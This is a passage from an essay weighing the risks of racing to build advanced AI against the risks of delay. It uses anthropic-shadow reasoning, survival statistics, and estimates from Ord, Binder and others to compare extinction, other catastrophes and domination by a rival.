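If a thousand planets each held a race with a 50 per cent chance of extinction, about 500 would have historians afterwards, and all of those historians would report that their planet survived. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, historians on about 999 planets would report the same thing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers, such as very large asteroid impacts, when they rely on how often these have happened.

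Philosophers disagree about how strong this bias is. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against some of the stronger claims about it. One can reasonably argue that survival is at least some evidence of safety, since in the example a safe race leaves survivors on twice as many planets as a dangerous one.

Even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, there have been too few races to show that the risk is low enough. If each race had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, people would still survive five in a row 59 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 2 per cent, historians would need about 150 similar races without a disaster. To be as confident that it was below 0.08 per cent, they would need more than 3,700. Near-misses such as the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983 can add evidence, because people survived to record them.

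The list of spillovers has the same problem, because radar, microchips and cheap bandwidth all come from races that left people alive to use them.

### Can a tiny risk of a vast loss justify anything?

Critics object that under this kind of reasoning, a large enough loss can outweigh any benefit, however unlikely the loss is. If extinction meant losing a billion years' income, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be enough to justify forbidding a two-year advance worth half the world's income. Almost any invention might carry a risk that small, and so might forbidding it. Nobody can estimate either risk accurately enough to say which is larger.

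This is a good reason to distrust conclusions that depend on a vast future, but the case against a dangerous race does not depend on one. The 0.08 and 2 per cent figures assume a loss of only 50 years' income. The 1.5 per cent figure counts only people already alive, and it assumes that AI would end death altogether. Jones likewise finds in his 2025 paper that, even if future generations are given no value, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios.

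The risk may not be tiny. Even if 10 per cent is far too high and the real figure is 1 per cent, racing would still fail the 0.08 per cent test if it accounted for more than about a twelfth of that risk. But critics still have to show how a race adds to the risk, because the mere possibility of disaster should not count for much.

### Delay can be irreversible too

A slower pace may expose people to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explains that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also postpones any help it could give against threats such as engineered diseases. Delay lowers the total risk if AI is a large enough part of it, and raises it if the other threats are larger.

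In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of deploying advanced AI against the risk that another catastrophe happens first, and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational. In a model like this, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance of a different catastrophe that year. For example, if other threats carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait when another year of research would lower the risk from AI from 5 to 4.5 per cent, but not once it would lower that risk by only 0.05 percentage points.

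In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. On those figures, a two-year delay in AI development would add about 0.07 percentage points of risk from pandemics. The delay would make up for this if it reduced the risk from AI from 10 to 9.9 per cent. These are one person's guesses, and AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely. Still, getting AI's help against other catastrophes sooner looks like a weak reason to race unless safety research is making almost no progress.

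A badly designed pause may create risks greater than those of the wait itself. Bostrom warns in his 2026 paper that a pause could push AI development into secret military programmes or to less careful countries. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI could also advance suddenly when the pause ended. He worries that a temporary pause might become permanent, and the benefits of superintelligence would be lost. This loss is less final than extinction because a later government could still lift the ban, but people who died before then would have missed those benefits.

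A rival's victory is the hardest of these dangers to judge. Dictatorships have usually ended eventually, but one that controlled far more capable AI than anybody else might last indefinitely. Suppose a country that slowed down alone would lower the chance of extinction from 5 to 3 per cent but raise the chance of permanent domination by a rival from 1 to 4 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is slightly better, with a total risk of 6 per cent against 7. If domination is half as bad as extinction, slowing down is slightly better, because the weighted totals become 5.5 per cent for racing and 5 for slowing down. If the rival agreed to slow down too, the chance of domination might stay at 1 per cent, and slowing down would be clearly better in both cases.
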